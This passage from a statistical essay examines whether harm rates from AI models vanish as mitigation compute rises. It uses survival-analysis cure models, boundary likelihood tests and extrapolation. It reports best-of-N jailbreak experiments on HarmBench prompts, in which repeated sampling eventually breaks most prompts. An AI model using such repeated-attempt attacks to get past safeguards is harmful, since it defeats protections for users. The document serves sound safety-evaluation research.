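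The harm rate therefore decays to zero exactly when, for every positive threshold, the share of queries with risk above that threshold also decays to zero. If the harm rate never falls below a floor f, the upper bound with τ = f/2 implies that at least a share f/2 of queries have a risk above f/2 at every budget. A floor thus requires a share of dangerous queries that mitigation never eliminates, although the particular queries could change from one budget to the next.

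The fitted line estimates this share as exp(aψ + b), where ψ is the score for a risk of τ. The table shows hypothetical results for two cases. In the first, every hundredfold increase in compute makes each level of risk in the tail ten times rarer. In the second, mitigation works well on ordinary queries but less well on the most dangerous ones, so the tail becomes flatter.

| Mitigation compute C | Tail shrinks: risk exceeded by one query in 1,000 | Tail shrinks: forecast for one in a million | Tail flattens: risk exceeded by one query in 1,000 | Tail flattens: forecast for one in a million |
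|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0013 | 0.00001 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.00034 | 0.000001 | 0.0029 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000006 | 0.00007 | 0.0000001 | 0.0040 |

A developer who looked only at the tested queries would see almost the same improvement in both cases. The risk exceeded by one query in 100 would fall further in the second case (from 10^−6 to 10^−10) than in the first (to about 2 × 10^−9). But the forecast for the worst query in a million falls by a factor of about 19 in the first case and triples in the second. The second pattern would be a strong reason to collect more queries and look for what the mitigation is missing, though it wouldn't prove there is a floor.

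At C = 10,000, the two forecasts differ by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 evaluation queries, so a single fit at each budget could easily point to the wrong case. They also forecast the share of queries above a risk threshold, measuring risk as the probability of a key word in the answer. Those forecasts had an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, and averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved it. Using the same queries at every budget should also help, since some of the error from drawing an unusual set would then affect every fit in the same way.

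Comparing the shape of the tail would take even more data. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in the shape parameter ξ between two conditions with 80% power takes about 1,570 extreme values per condition, which means about 31,400 prompts per condition if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Comparing only the shape could also miss real progress, because safety training that lowers every score by the same factor leaves the shape unchanged, as Schwarzer and Niekum note.

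The comparison also assumes that the forecasts are about equally accurate at every budget, but mitigation can change their accuracy. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small model to keep a password secret. In one version of the experiment, the highest probability of leaking it fell from about 0.1 to about 10^−12, while the squared error of the forecast more than doubled. A trend in the forecasts can therefore reflect changes in their error as well as in risk. The queries must also come from the same distribution each time, since Eshra and colleagues found that estimates of extreme behaviour varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

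Rare kinds of query are the most serious difficulty. Suppose that one query in 50,000 belongs to a kind with a 10% risk of a harmful output, and that mitigation has no effect on it. These queries alone would keep the harm rate from falling below two in a million. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them, so the lines would be fitted only to other queries and could show the tail shrinking at every budget. The developer would need about 150,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if the evaluation covers every important kind of query and the tail shrinks at each budget tested, the developer still needs a shape assumption to conclude that it would keep shrinking at larger budgets.

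## Failures that mitigation never removes, and tests for a plateau

If mitigation never lowers the risk for some share of queries, the harm rate has a floor, however well mitigation works on the rest. The harm rate can also seem to level off when mitigation works on every query but very slowly on a few. In both cases, a small group of queries still gets harmful outputs at the largest compute budget available, and the developer has to judge whether more compute would shrink that group to nothing.

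### How fast declines average into a slow one

Suppose that mitigation lowers the risk of each query exponentially:

q(C) = exp(−λC).

C = 0 now means no mitigation, and λ sets how fast the risk falls as C increases. If λ = 0.5, the risk halves with every 1.4 units of compute. For simplicity, every query starts with a risk of 100%. If they all started at 20%, every harm rate below would be a fifth as large.

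Now let λ vary across queries according to a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β. Its density is

β^α·λ^(α−1)·exp(−βλ)/Γ(α),

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one. The harm rate is the average of exp(−λC) over this distribution. Multiplying the density by exp(−λC) only changes exp(−βλ) to exp(−(β + C)λ), so the integral is the same as before with β + C in place of β. This gives

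p(C) = [β/(β + C)]^α = (1 + C/β)^−α.

For large C, the harm rate follows a power law with exponent α, although no individual query does. The decline slows because mitigation soon removes most of the risk from queries with high λ, leaving mainly those with low λ. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the average λ starts at 0.5. At C = 99, the average weighted by each query's remaining risk is only 0.005. The median query then has a risk of about 2 × 10^−10, but 9.4% of queries still have a risk above one half, and the harm rate is 10%.

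A persistent fraction π, for which λ is exactly zero, adds a floor:

p(C) = π + (1 − π)(1 + C/β)^−α.

The table compares three cases with α = 0.5 and β = 1. In the last column, 1% of queries improve extremely slowly instead of not at all.

| Mitigation compute C | No persistent fraction | 1% of queries with λ = 0 | 1% of queries with λ = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31.6% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| 99 | 10.0% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
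| 999 | 3.16% | 4.13% | 4.13% |
| 9,999 | 1.00% | 1.99% | 1.98% |
| 999,999 | 0.10% | 1.10% | 0.47% |

At C = 99, the persistent fraction adds less than one percentage point to a harm rate of 10%. At C = 9,999, it doubles the rate, which a large evaluation could detect if the developer knew what the rate would be without the persistent fraction. But the last two columns, only one of which has a floor, are practically identical up to C = 9,999.

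The limit depends on how λ is distributed near zero. If λ is above some positive minimum for every query, the harm rate falls at least exponentially. If the density near zero behaves like λ^(α−1), as it does for the gamma distribution, the harm rate follows a power law. The harm rate has a floor only if a positive share of queries have λ at exactly zero. A developer whose largest budget is M learns almost nothing about the distribution near zero, because the harm rate on any query with λ far below 1/M has hardly changed.

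### Evidence from repeated attempts

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from the experiments mentioned earlier in which an attacker repeats the same prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that k attempts all fail is about exp(−qk), so k corresponds to C and q to λ.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of q near zero behaves like q^(b−1). They found distributions of roughly this shape in data on 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.256 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 0.492 (GPT-4o Mini) for six commercial models on these prompts, and from 0.194 to 0.370 for small open models attempting 128 mathematics problems.

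Llama 3 8B, the exception, also supports the explanation. It produced a harmful output for every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of prompts with success rates near zero. Its curve fell faster than any power law.

The exponential decline for each prompt follows from assuming that attempts are independent, so it reveals little. The distribution of success rates across prompts is more informative, but the data on it are limited. The attackers stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts, so a prompt that never worked could have any success rate well below one in 10,000, including zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that power laws may be common in published results partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty and researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. A different set of queries might not produce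 a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, put the same idea to a harder test by making forecasts. They assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, which covers numbers between zero and one and has shape parameters α and β. The share of queries that an attacker still hasn't broken after N attempts is then approximately

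[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^−α.

They combined three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges, and made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench prompts in each of the 12 combinations. Using only 100 attempts per prompt, they forecast the share of prompts broken within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 individual results average 1.66.)

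A simpler forecast, which treated each prompt's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. This error arises because the method treats some prompts as unbreakable when they have only resisted attack so far. If an attacker fails 100 times out of 100, for example, it sets the prompt's success rate to zero. In one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, 7.4% of prompts were still unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The beta model forecast 10.6%, and the simple method forecast 22.8%. Most of that 22.8% is a false floor created by the zero estimates.

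The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check in 9 of the 12 combinations, and the fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 across all 12. Feng and colleagues link the failed checks partly to an excess of prompts with success rates near zero or one. They also derive a version in which the attacker can never break a fraction π of prompts, so the unbroken share levels off at π. This curve has the same form as the harm rate with a persistent fraction, but here a plateau is good for the developer. The forecasts described above use the version without π, and a forecast that extends only from 100 attempts to 1,000 couldn't rule out a small π.

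All these curves show how results change with the number of attempts against a fixed model. Applying the same mathematics to mitigation compute is an inference that neither paper tests. The exponential decline for each prompt over repeated attempts follows from the rules of probability, but no such rule determines how another unit of safety training changes a query's risk. Training can raise that risk as well as lower it, and training on one query can change the risk of others.

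The shape of the harm rate curve can't confirm the mechanism either. If every query followed the same curve, (1 + C)^−0.5, the harm rate would still match the table's second column. At C = 99, every query would then have a 10% risk, whereas in the gamma mixture most queries would be almost perfectly safe and about one in eleven would still be more likely than not to get a harmful output. Sampling each of a few hundred queries repeatedly would easily distinguish the two explanations.

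### Survival analysis and patients who never relapse

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they ask whether a treatment has cured some patients for good. At the end of a trial, some patients haven't relapsed, and the data don't directly show which of them would relapse later. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has methods for this that also apply to harmful outputs.

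| In a cancer trial | In a mitigation study |
|---|---|
| Patient | Query |
| Time since treatment | Mitigation compute C |
| Relapse | The query becomes safe |
| Patient who never relapses | Query that never becomes safe |
| End of follow-up | Largest budget tested |

The event is bad in the trial and good in the mitigation study, so the "cured" patients correspond to the persistent fraction.

"Safe" needs a definition, such as a risk that falls below 1% and stays there at larger budgets. Let S(C) be the share of queries that aren't yet safe at budget C. The standard model, which statisticians call a mixture cure model, is

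S(C) = π + (1 − π)·S_u(C),

where S_u(C) is the share not yet safe among the queries that eventually become safe. S(C) is the share of queries above a risk threshold, which the previous section used to bound the harm rate. If π is positive with a threshold of 1%, the harm rate has a floor of at least 0.01π.

With the gamma mixture and no persistent fraction, 24% of queries are still unsafe by this definition at C = 99, and 2.4% are at C = 9,999. A hundredfold increase in compute cuts the share tenfold, as it did the harm rate, so the compute budget at which a query becomes safe also has a power-law tail with exponent 0.5.

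Statisticians estimate S with the Kaplan-Meier curve, which steps down at each event and allows for patients who leave the study early. A long flat stretch at the end suggests that some patients will never relapse. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with one arm of a leukaemia trial that lasted about 7.3 years. The curve had a clear plateau, with no events for more than a year before the end. With the same data cut off after one year, the curve was still stepping down.

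Stopping too early can distort the results in either direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study by Othus and others that analysed six cancer trials, each at two lengths of follow-up. Estimates of average survival from cure models sometimes changed meaningfully between the two, in an unpredictable direction.

### Testing whether follow-up is sufficient

In the 1990s, the statisticians Maller and Zhou set out the condition under which the height of a plateau can be used to estimate the persistent fraction. The longest possible follow-up must be at least as long as the longest time the event can take in subjects who will have it. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2018) restates the theorem that the plateau's height converges to the true fraction as the sample grows if and only if this condition holds. Otherwise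 the height converges to a number that is too high, because it includes subjects whose event is still to come.

Maller and Zhou also proposed a test of the condition. It starts from the hypothesis that follow-up is too short and rejects it if the quiet stretch after the last event is long enough:

1. Measure the length of the quiet stretch, from the last event to the end of follow-up.
2. Go back by the same length from the last event, and count the events in that window, including the last one. Call the count N.
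3. With n subjects, calculate (1 − N/n)^n, which estimates how probable such a long quiet stretch would be if follow-up were too short.
4. Conclude that follow-up is sufficient if this number is below 0.05.

The test needs three events in the window because (1 − N/n)^n is about exp(−N), which is also why 3 appears in the rule of three.

This test gives false alarms too often. Suppose a developer follows every query to the same budget, and queries are still becoming safe at a steady rate when testing stops. The test rejects whenever the final stretch without events is longer than the two gaps before it combined. For events at random times, this happens with probability 1/4, so the actual error rate is 25% rather than the nominal 5%. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) recounts that Maller and Zhou themselves noticed the error rate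 could be too high.

The result also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Suppose a developer tests 300 queries up to C = 10,000. The last three to become safe do so at 1,500, 2,500 and 5,500, and the earlier ones do so before 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the window runs from 1,000 to 5,500 and contains three events, so the test finds follow-up sufficient with a value of 0.049. On a logarithmic axis, the window runs from 3,025 to 5,500 and contains one event, so the value is 0.37 and the test does not find follow-up sufficient. A later version of the test by Shen uses the ratio of the two times instead of their difference. According to Yuen and Musta, this version controls the error rate better but still imperfectly.

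#### Reversing the hypotheses

In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023) start from the opposite hypothesis, that follow-up is sufficient. They estimate the share of subjects who will ever have the event in two ways, once from the end of the observed curve and once by extrapolating beyond it. They reject the hypothesis if the extrapolated share is larger by more than a threshold, which they set by recalculating the difference on many resamples of the data.

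In one set of simulations, the test wrongly rejected sufficient follow-up in 3% to 11% of cases. With 400 subjects, of whom 30% would never have the event, it detected insufficient follow-up in 13% to 65% of cases, depending on the length of follow-up. With 1,800 subjects, it did so in at least 94%. Failure to reject sufficient follow-up in a small study is therefore weak evidence of a plateau.

Yuen and Musta argue that it is usually safer to start from the hypothesis that follow-up is insufficient, because wrongly assuming that it is sufficient makes the cure fraction look too high. That error is optimistic in medicine but pessimistic for a developer, who would give up on mitigation that still works. The opposite error is to continue mitigation that has stopped working, in the hope that the remaining queries will become safe. Which hypothesis to start from depends on which error would be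 worse.

Neither test can show that the harm rate falls to zero. Rejecting the hypothesis that follow-up was sufficient shows only that some unsafe queries would still become safe. The rate could fall further and then level off above zero.

#### Practically sufficient follow-up

Yuen and Musta point out that the original condition is unrealistic even in medicine, because in rare cases cancer returns after 20 years. They call follow-up practically sufficient if at most a small share ε of the events, such as 1%, occur after it ends. The plateau then overstates the persistent fraction by at most ε.

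Yuen and Musta test whether follow-up is practically sufficient, meaning that at most a fraction ε of the events are still to come when the study ends. They assume that events become no more frequent over time in the tail of the distribution, and the analyst chooses a later time by which practically every remaining event would have happened. If more than ε of the events were still to come, they would have to fall between the end of the study and that later time. Events at the end of the study would then have to be at least as frequent as the average over that period, which is more than ε divided by the period's length. If the estimated frequency is clearly lower than that, the analyst concludes that follow-up is practically sufficient. In Yuen and Musta's simulations, this test controlled errors better and had more power than earlier tests of the same hypothesis.

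A simplified version of the test shows how many queries a developer might need. Let M be the largest budget tested, and assume that nearly all queries can become safe and that practically all of those do so by 100M. On a logarithmic axis, the range from M to 100M covers two factors of ten. If 1% of queries were still to become safe, at least 0.5% must have become safe between M/10 and M. A developer who tested 600 queries and saw none become safe between M/10 and M could reject, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that 1% were still to do so. On an ordinary axis, the same argument takes about 33,000 queries, because the range from M to 100M is then 99 times as long as the range tested so far. The logarithmic version needs fewer queries because it makes a stronger assumption, that each further tenfold increase in compute makes no more queries safe than the one before.

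The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about 100M. If the tail were a power law with an exponent of 0.1, 63% of the queries still unsafe at M would remain unsafe at 100M.

#### The RECeUS procedure

Selukar and Othus combined the search for a persistent fraction and the check on follow-up into one procedure, RECeUS, which Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain step by step. The analyst fits several standard curves, with and without a persistent fraction, and compares them using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. If a curve without a persistent fraction wins, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the analyst estimates π and the ratio

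r = S_u(M)/S(M),

which compares the share still waiting for the event among subjects who will have it with the share of all subjects who haven't had it. The recommended thresholds are π above 0.025 and r below 0.05.

A persistent fraction of 1% would fail the first threshold however long the follow-up. With a persistent fraction of 5% in the gamma mixture, 7.3% of queries are still unsafe at C = 9,999, and r is about 0.33. Reducing r to below 0.05 would require a budget of about 850,000. The procedure therefore suits cases where the persistent fraction is large and the tail falls quickly.

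The answer RECeUS gives also depends on which curves the analyst tries. The tails of two common choices, the Weibull and gamma distributions, eventually fall faster than any power law. If the true tail is a power law and the analyst tries only these two, the persistent fraction may be the only parameter that can account for the slow decline. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time*, note that RECeUS isn't a formal test.

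### A power-law tail has no end

Maller and Zhou's condition requires a latest possible time for the event, and a power law doesn't have one. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2019), in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions*, observe that no finite follow-up is sufficient with such tails. At every budget, some queries that would eventually become safe are still unsafe, so the plateau at the largest budget estimates the share still unsafe there, which is always higher than the persistent fraction.

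Setting a tolerance helps, but a power law greatly increases the follow-up needed to meet it. Silva-Resende and colleagues use a fitted Weibull curve to calculate how much more follow-up a study needs for a given tolerance. For an exponential curve, a special case of the Weibull, reducing the share of events still to come from 1% to 0.1% takes only 50% more follow-up. For a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the same reduction takes a hundred times as much follow-up. A developer who used a Weibull curve for queries with a power-law tail could therefore greatly underestimate the compute needed to reach the plateau.

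Extrapolation is an alternative to waiting. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom's 2018 method assumes a power-law tail, which in extreme value theory corresponds to a positive shape parameter. It uses the curve at three times, each the same multiple of the one before. Let a, b and c be the shares of queries still unsafe at budgets M/100, M/10 and M. If the tail is a power law plus a constant, each drop is the same fraction of the drop before it, and the sum of all the future drops has a simple formula. Subtracting that sum from c leaves the persistent fraction:

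π = (ac − b²)/(a + c − 2b).

In the gamma mixture with no persistent fraction, a developer with 300 queries would expect about 72 to be unsafe at C = 100, 23 at C = 1,000 and 7 at C = 10,000. From these counts, the formula gives a persistent fraction of −0.3%, close to the true value of zero. With a persistent fraction of 1%, the expected counts are 74, 26 and 10, and the formula gives 0.7%.

The estimate is very sensitive to chance. If 10 queries instead of 7 were unsafe at the largest budget in the first case, the estimate would rise to 1.8%. With 300 queries, its standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, nearly twice the persistent fraction the developer is trying to detect. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take more than 4,000 queries.

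More queries reduce only this random error. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom prove that, as the sample grows, their estimate approaches a value that depends on when follow-up ends, and that this value approaches the truth only as follow-up gets longer. If the tail doesn't look like a power law at the tested budgets, the estimate will be wrong however many queries the developer uses. Their 2019 method also lets the persistent fraction depend on known features of each subject. For queries, that could show whether a plateau comes mainly from one topic or style of request.

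Xie and colleagues designed their test for tails lighter than a power law, such as the Weibull and log-normal. But the logarithm of a variable with a power-law tail has an exponential tail, which is light enough for their test. Their extrapolation also uses the same three-point formula, with equally spaced times in place of equal multiples. A developer could therefore try their test with log C on the horizontal axis. Their proofs wouldn't automatically carry over, because they concern follow-up that extends past the last possible event, and a power law has no last possible event, even on a log scale.

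### Where queries differ from patients

Clinicians often record when an event happened, at least to within days or weeks. A developer who tests only a handful of budgets, perhaps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, knows only that a query became safe somewhere between two of them. Maller and Zhou's test doesn't work on these data because it depends on the exact position of the last event. The three-point formula needs only the share of unsafe queries at each budget, so developers can use it instead.

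Patients also join and leave a trial at different times, whereas a developer normally tests every query up to the same maximum budget. The Kaplan-Meier curve is then just the share of queries not yet safe at each budget. But critical values that statisticians worked out for other patterns of follow-up don't apply. One version of Maller and Zhou's test, for example, uses simulations that assume follow-up times are spread evenly over a range.

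When mitigation stops at the same point for every query, there is also no data on what happens beyond that point. Extending safety training requires a new training run, even to follow a few queries, but if the mitigation is extra reasoning at answer time, the developer could allow much more of it for only the queries that are still unsafe.

The most serious difference is that a developer can't observe whether a query is safe. Suppose the developer samples 100 outputs at each budget and records a query as safe from the first budget at which none is harmful. A query with a constant 1% risk of a harmful output has a 37% chance of passing each test and a 90% chance of passing at least one of five, so the developer would wrongly record most such queries as having become safe. Requiring the query to pass at every larger budget as well reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the query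 can pass the last test by luck.

It is better to model the counts of harmful outputs directly than to use a safe or unsafe label. Feng and colleagues do this for attempts, with a likelihood that accounts for the small number of tries per prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution of success rates, allowing for prompts too hard to measure. On synthetic data, their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the relative error they got by fitting a line to the average curve.

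For mitigation, the developer could treat the count of harmful outputs for each query at each budget C as binomial with risk exp(−λC). The model would set λ to zero for a share π of queries and draw it from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β for the rest, and the developer would estimate α, β and π together. Testing more queries would help more than sampling more outputs from each. In a calculation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 queries. Queries with much lower risks would need more outputs each.

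Such a model would use all the data, but the estimate of π would still depend on the assumed distribution of λ near zero. In the gamma mixture with no persistent fraction, 1.1% of queries have λ below 1/9,999. At C = 9,999, these queries keep at least 37% of their original risk, and those with the lowest λ have hardly improved. A developer looking for a persistent fraction of 1% would have to separate it from this slightly larger group of slow queries, using a formula for the expected number of slow queries.

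## Comparing a power law with a power law plus a constant

Following each query through several budgets takes a lot of data, and a developer may have only the overall harm rate at each budget. It is still possible to fit curves to those rates and ask whether they level off. The usual comparison is between a pure power law,

p(C) = A·C^−α,

and a power law plus a constant,

p(C) = c + A·C^−α,

where A and α are positive and c is at least zero. (The capital C is still mitigation compute.) If the longer formula holds at every budget, c is the floor. Setting c to zero gives the pure power law, so the longer formula always fits at least as well. The developer has to judge whether it fits better by more than chance would explain.

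### Fitting both curves to counts

Suppose a developer draws 2,000 independent outputs at each of four budgets and finds 200, 50, 17 and 9 harmful ones. These simulated counts are the averages that a known curve would produce, rounded to whole numbers, so chance has almost no effect on the results below. The curve's formula appears later, after the methods' estimates of it.

The simplest way to fit a power law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of the rates. But this gives the 9 harmful outputs at the largest budget as much weight as the 200 at the smallest, and it can't handle a count of zero at all. It is better to use the binomial likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts under a given curve. If nᵢ outputs at budget Cᵢ include kᵢ harmful ones, its logarithm is, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the curve,

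ln L = Σ [kᵢ·ln p(Cᵢ) + (nᵢ − kᵢ)·ln(1 − p(Cᵢ))].

The best fit is the curve that maximizes ln L. For these counts, the best pure power law is 0.0971·C^−0.519, and the best power law plus a constant is 0.0035 + 0.0965·C^−0.648.

| Mitigation compute C | Harmful outputs in 2,000 | Expected, pure power law | Expected, with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 194.3 | 199.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 58.9 | 50.3 |
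| 100 | 17 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 5.4 | 9.1 |

The pure power law predicts too many harmful outputs at C = 10 and too few at C = 1,000. Adding a constant of 0.35% almost removes both errors. But with three adjustable numbers and only four counts, nearly any curve that bends the right way would fit well.

### Testing whether the constant is zero

The likelihood-ratio test measures the improvement in fit with the statistic

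W = 2·(ln L with the constant − ln L without it).

For these counts, W is 3.66. To interpret this value, the developer needs to know how large W tends to be when the constant c is zero. The standard answer, from Wilks' theorem, is that with enough data W follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. A variable with this distribution exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a developer who relied on it would narrowly fail to reject c = 0 at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.056.

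But Wilks' theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires the true value of every parameter to lie strictly inside its allowed range. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) lists this among the theorem's regularity conditions. A harm rate can't approach a negative limit, so c = 0 is at the edge of the allowed range for c.

If the constant is really zero and the fit could use negative values, noise would make the estimate negative about half the time. With negative values ruled out, all of those cases give an estimate of exactly zero and W = 0. In the other half, W behaves as Wilks' theorem predicts. *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (2025) traces this 50:50 mixture to work by Chernoff in 1954. It implies that

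P(W > t) = ½·P(χ² > t)

for any positive t. For a 5% error rate, the developer therefore needs the value that the chi-square distribution exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.71. Since 3.66 is above 2.71, the correct test rejects a constant of zero, with a p-value of 0.028.

This threshold also assumes independent outputs. If they cluster by query or template, W is too large. A design effect of two would reduce 3.66 to about 1.8, which is below the threshold.

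### When the exponent is close to zero

The 50:50 mixture applies only if the other regularity conditions hold, and they fail when α is close to zero. If α is exactly zero, C^−α equals one at every budget and the longer formula becomes p = c + A. The data can then determine only the sum of c and A, so a rate of 1% could be all floor, all power law or any combination of the two.

The two forms are also hard to tell apart when α is small but still above zero. For example, 0.01·C^−0.02 has no floor and 0.005 + 0.005·C^−0.04 has a floor at 0.5%, but both equal 1% at C = 1. At C = 1,000 they have fallen to 0.871% and 0.879%, and telling those rates apart would take about five million outputs at that budget.

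The Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best values, is close to singular here. The likelihood hardly falls in one direction, where c goes up while A goes down, because this barely changes the curve. Bertinelli Salucci, Reiersrud and colleagues (2025), in *The asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic*, point out that Chernoff's result requires the information to be positive definite, which means that the likelihood must fall in every direction. They study searches for two peaks in physics data, where a second parameter is often at the edge of its range as well. That alone changes the mixture, even if the second parameter isn't being tested. A developer who requires α to be at least zero has the same problem when the true α is zero.

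Mitchell, Allman and Rhodes (2018), in *Hypothesis testing near singularities and boundaries*, found in simulations that chi-square thresholds can make a test reject too rarely or too often near such points. This matters here because the main alternative to a floor is a harm rate that falls very slowly, which puts the test near such a point.

The practical remedy is to simulate. The developer generates several thousand sets of counts from the best-fitting pure power law, fits both formulas to each set, and records how often W exceeds its value in the real data. Brazzale and Mameli recommend caution even here. They describe a mixture problem in which simulating the theoretical large-sample distribution would be totally misleading, although the parametric bootstrap, which simulates at the actual sample size as described here, still gives a usable approximation. The answer may also depend on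 the exponent used to generate the counts, so it is worth trying several that fit the data.

### AIC and BIC

Many researchers compare curves with an information criterion instead of a test. Two are common, and lower values are better for both:

AIC = 2m − 2·ln L,

BIC = m·ln N − 2·ln L,

where m is the number of parameters and N is the number of observations. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well a model would predict new data of the same kind. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates a comparison of the models' posterior probabilities.

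The constant adds one parameter, so the model with the constant has the lower AIC whenever W is above 2. In the simulated data, its AIC is lower by 1.66. The threshold of 2 is lenient, because W exceeds it about 8% of the time when the constant is zero and the 50:50 mixture holds.

For BIC, the developer has to decide what N is. If each output is an observation, N is 8,000 and the constant has to raise W by more than 8.99. BIC then favours the pure power law by 5.33, or odds of about 14 to 1 if the two models started out equally likely. If each budget is an observation, N is 4 and the penalty is only 1.39. BIC then favours adding the constant by 2.27, or odds of about 3 to 1. The likelihood is the same in both cases, because the four counts contain the same information about the curve as the 8,000 separate labels.

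Neither value of N is clearly right. The usual derivation of BIC also assumes that the parameters lie well inside their ranges, but c is at the edge of its range if it is zero. So reporting that the pure power law had the lower BIC means little without also giving N and the size of the difference.

### A range for the constant

Finding which values of c are consistent with the data is more useful than only choosing between c = 0 and c > 0. The developer can do this with a profile likelihood, which involves fixing c at some value, finding the best A and α for that value, and recording how much worse the fit is than the best fit overall. Repeating this for many values of c shows which ones remain plausible.

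| Constant c | Best exponent α | W for this c against the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 3.66 |
| 0.05% | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| 0.10% | 0.56 | 1.89 |
| 0.35% | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.72% | 0.77 | 3.82 |

A larger constant goes with a steeper power law, because the power-law term must fall faster for the sum to match the same observed rates. This trade-off means that a wide range of constants can fit the data.

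A 95% interval contains every c for which W is below the threshold, but near the boundary the threshold itself changes. Reiersrud, Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Confidence Curves for Bounded Parameters*, use a formula for W when the true value is close to the edge without being on it. If δ is the distance from the edge in standard errors, then for a positive t

P(W ≤ t) = Φ(√t) − Φ(−(t + δ²)/(2δ)) when t is at least δ²,

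and the ordinary chi-square probability when t is smaller. Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The resulting 5% threshold is 2.71 at the edge, about 3.31 one standard error away, and 3.84 from 1.96 standard errors onwards.

With these thresholds, the 95% interval for the constant runs from about 0.05% to 0.72%. Using 3.84 throughout would extend the interval to zero. The formula is exact for a normally distributed estimate with a known standard error. It is an approximation here because there were only 9 harmful outputs at the largest budget.

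Reiersrud and colleagues also show the problem with ignoring the boundary during the calculation and cutting off impossible values only at the end. Suppose the unrestricted estimate of c is −0.1%, with a standard error of 0.1%. The ordinary 68% interval lies entirely below zero, so cutting off negative values leaves nothing. The corrected interval runs from 0 to about 0.027%. A developer whose rates fall a little faster than a power law at the last budget could easily get a negative estimate like this.

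### Predicting a larger budget

A curve can fit the tested budgets well and still forecast larger ones badly. A better test is to fit both curves without the largest budget and see which one predicts it more accurately. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) recommends this for forecasts of training loss, along with repeating training runs and looking for trends in the errors, which can reveal that the slope or the constant is changing.

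Suppose the developer in the example had also tested 2,000 outputs at C = 10,000 and left the result out of the fits. The pure power law fitted to the smaller budgets predicts 1.6 harmful outputs among these 2,000, and the curve with a constant predicts 7.4. The known curve that generated the data gives an average of 5.3, so suppose the count is 5. That count is about six times as probable under the curve with a constant as under the pure power law.

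The likelihood-ratio test, AIC, the profile interval and the held-out budget all favour adding a constant to the power law, and BIC does too if N is the number of budgets. A developer with these results might reasonably report a floor of about 0.35%.

### A constant can stand in for a different shape

The counts came from a curve with no floor:

p(C) = 0.09·C^−0.7 + 0.01·C^−0.15.

This could describe two kinds of harmful output. One makes up 90% of the total at C = 1 and responds well to mitigation. The other falls by less than a third with each tenfold increase in compute, but the total still decays to zero. The slope on a log-log plot changes from about −0.65 at C = 1 to nearly −0.15 at very large compute budgets.

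The likelihood-ratio test correctly rejected a pure power law, since the data don't follow one. But the test compared it only with a power law plus a constant, so evidence against the pure power law counted as evidence for the constant. This can happen with any curve that flattens on a log-log plot.

Collecting more data at the same budgets makes the mistake worse. With 10,000 outputs at each budget, the expected counts are 1,000, 250, 86 and 43. W rises to 16.1, and even BIC with N = 40,000 now selects the model with the constant. The estimated floor is 0.33%, with a 95% interval from about 0.17% to 0.49%. The true rate at C = 1,000,000 is 0.13%, below the whole interval, and still falling.

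A developer could also have tried a logarithmic decline, in which the rate falls with a power of log C instead of a power of C. The curve

0.1/(1 + 0.5·log₁₀ C)^3.4

expects 200, 50.4, 18.9 and 8.9 harmful outputs at the four original budgets. That is nearly as good a fit as the one with a constant, also with three adjustable numbers, and it predicts 4.8 for the held-out count of 5. It decays to zero.

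| Mitigation compute C | True rate | Pure power law | With a constant | Logarithmic decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.27% | 0.08% | 0.37% | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13% | 0.0075% | 0.35% | 0.09% |
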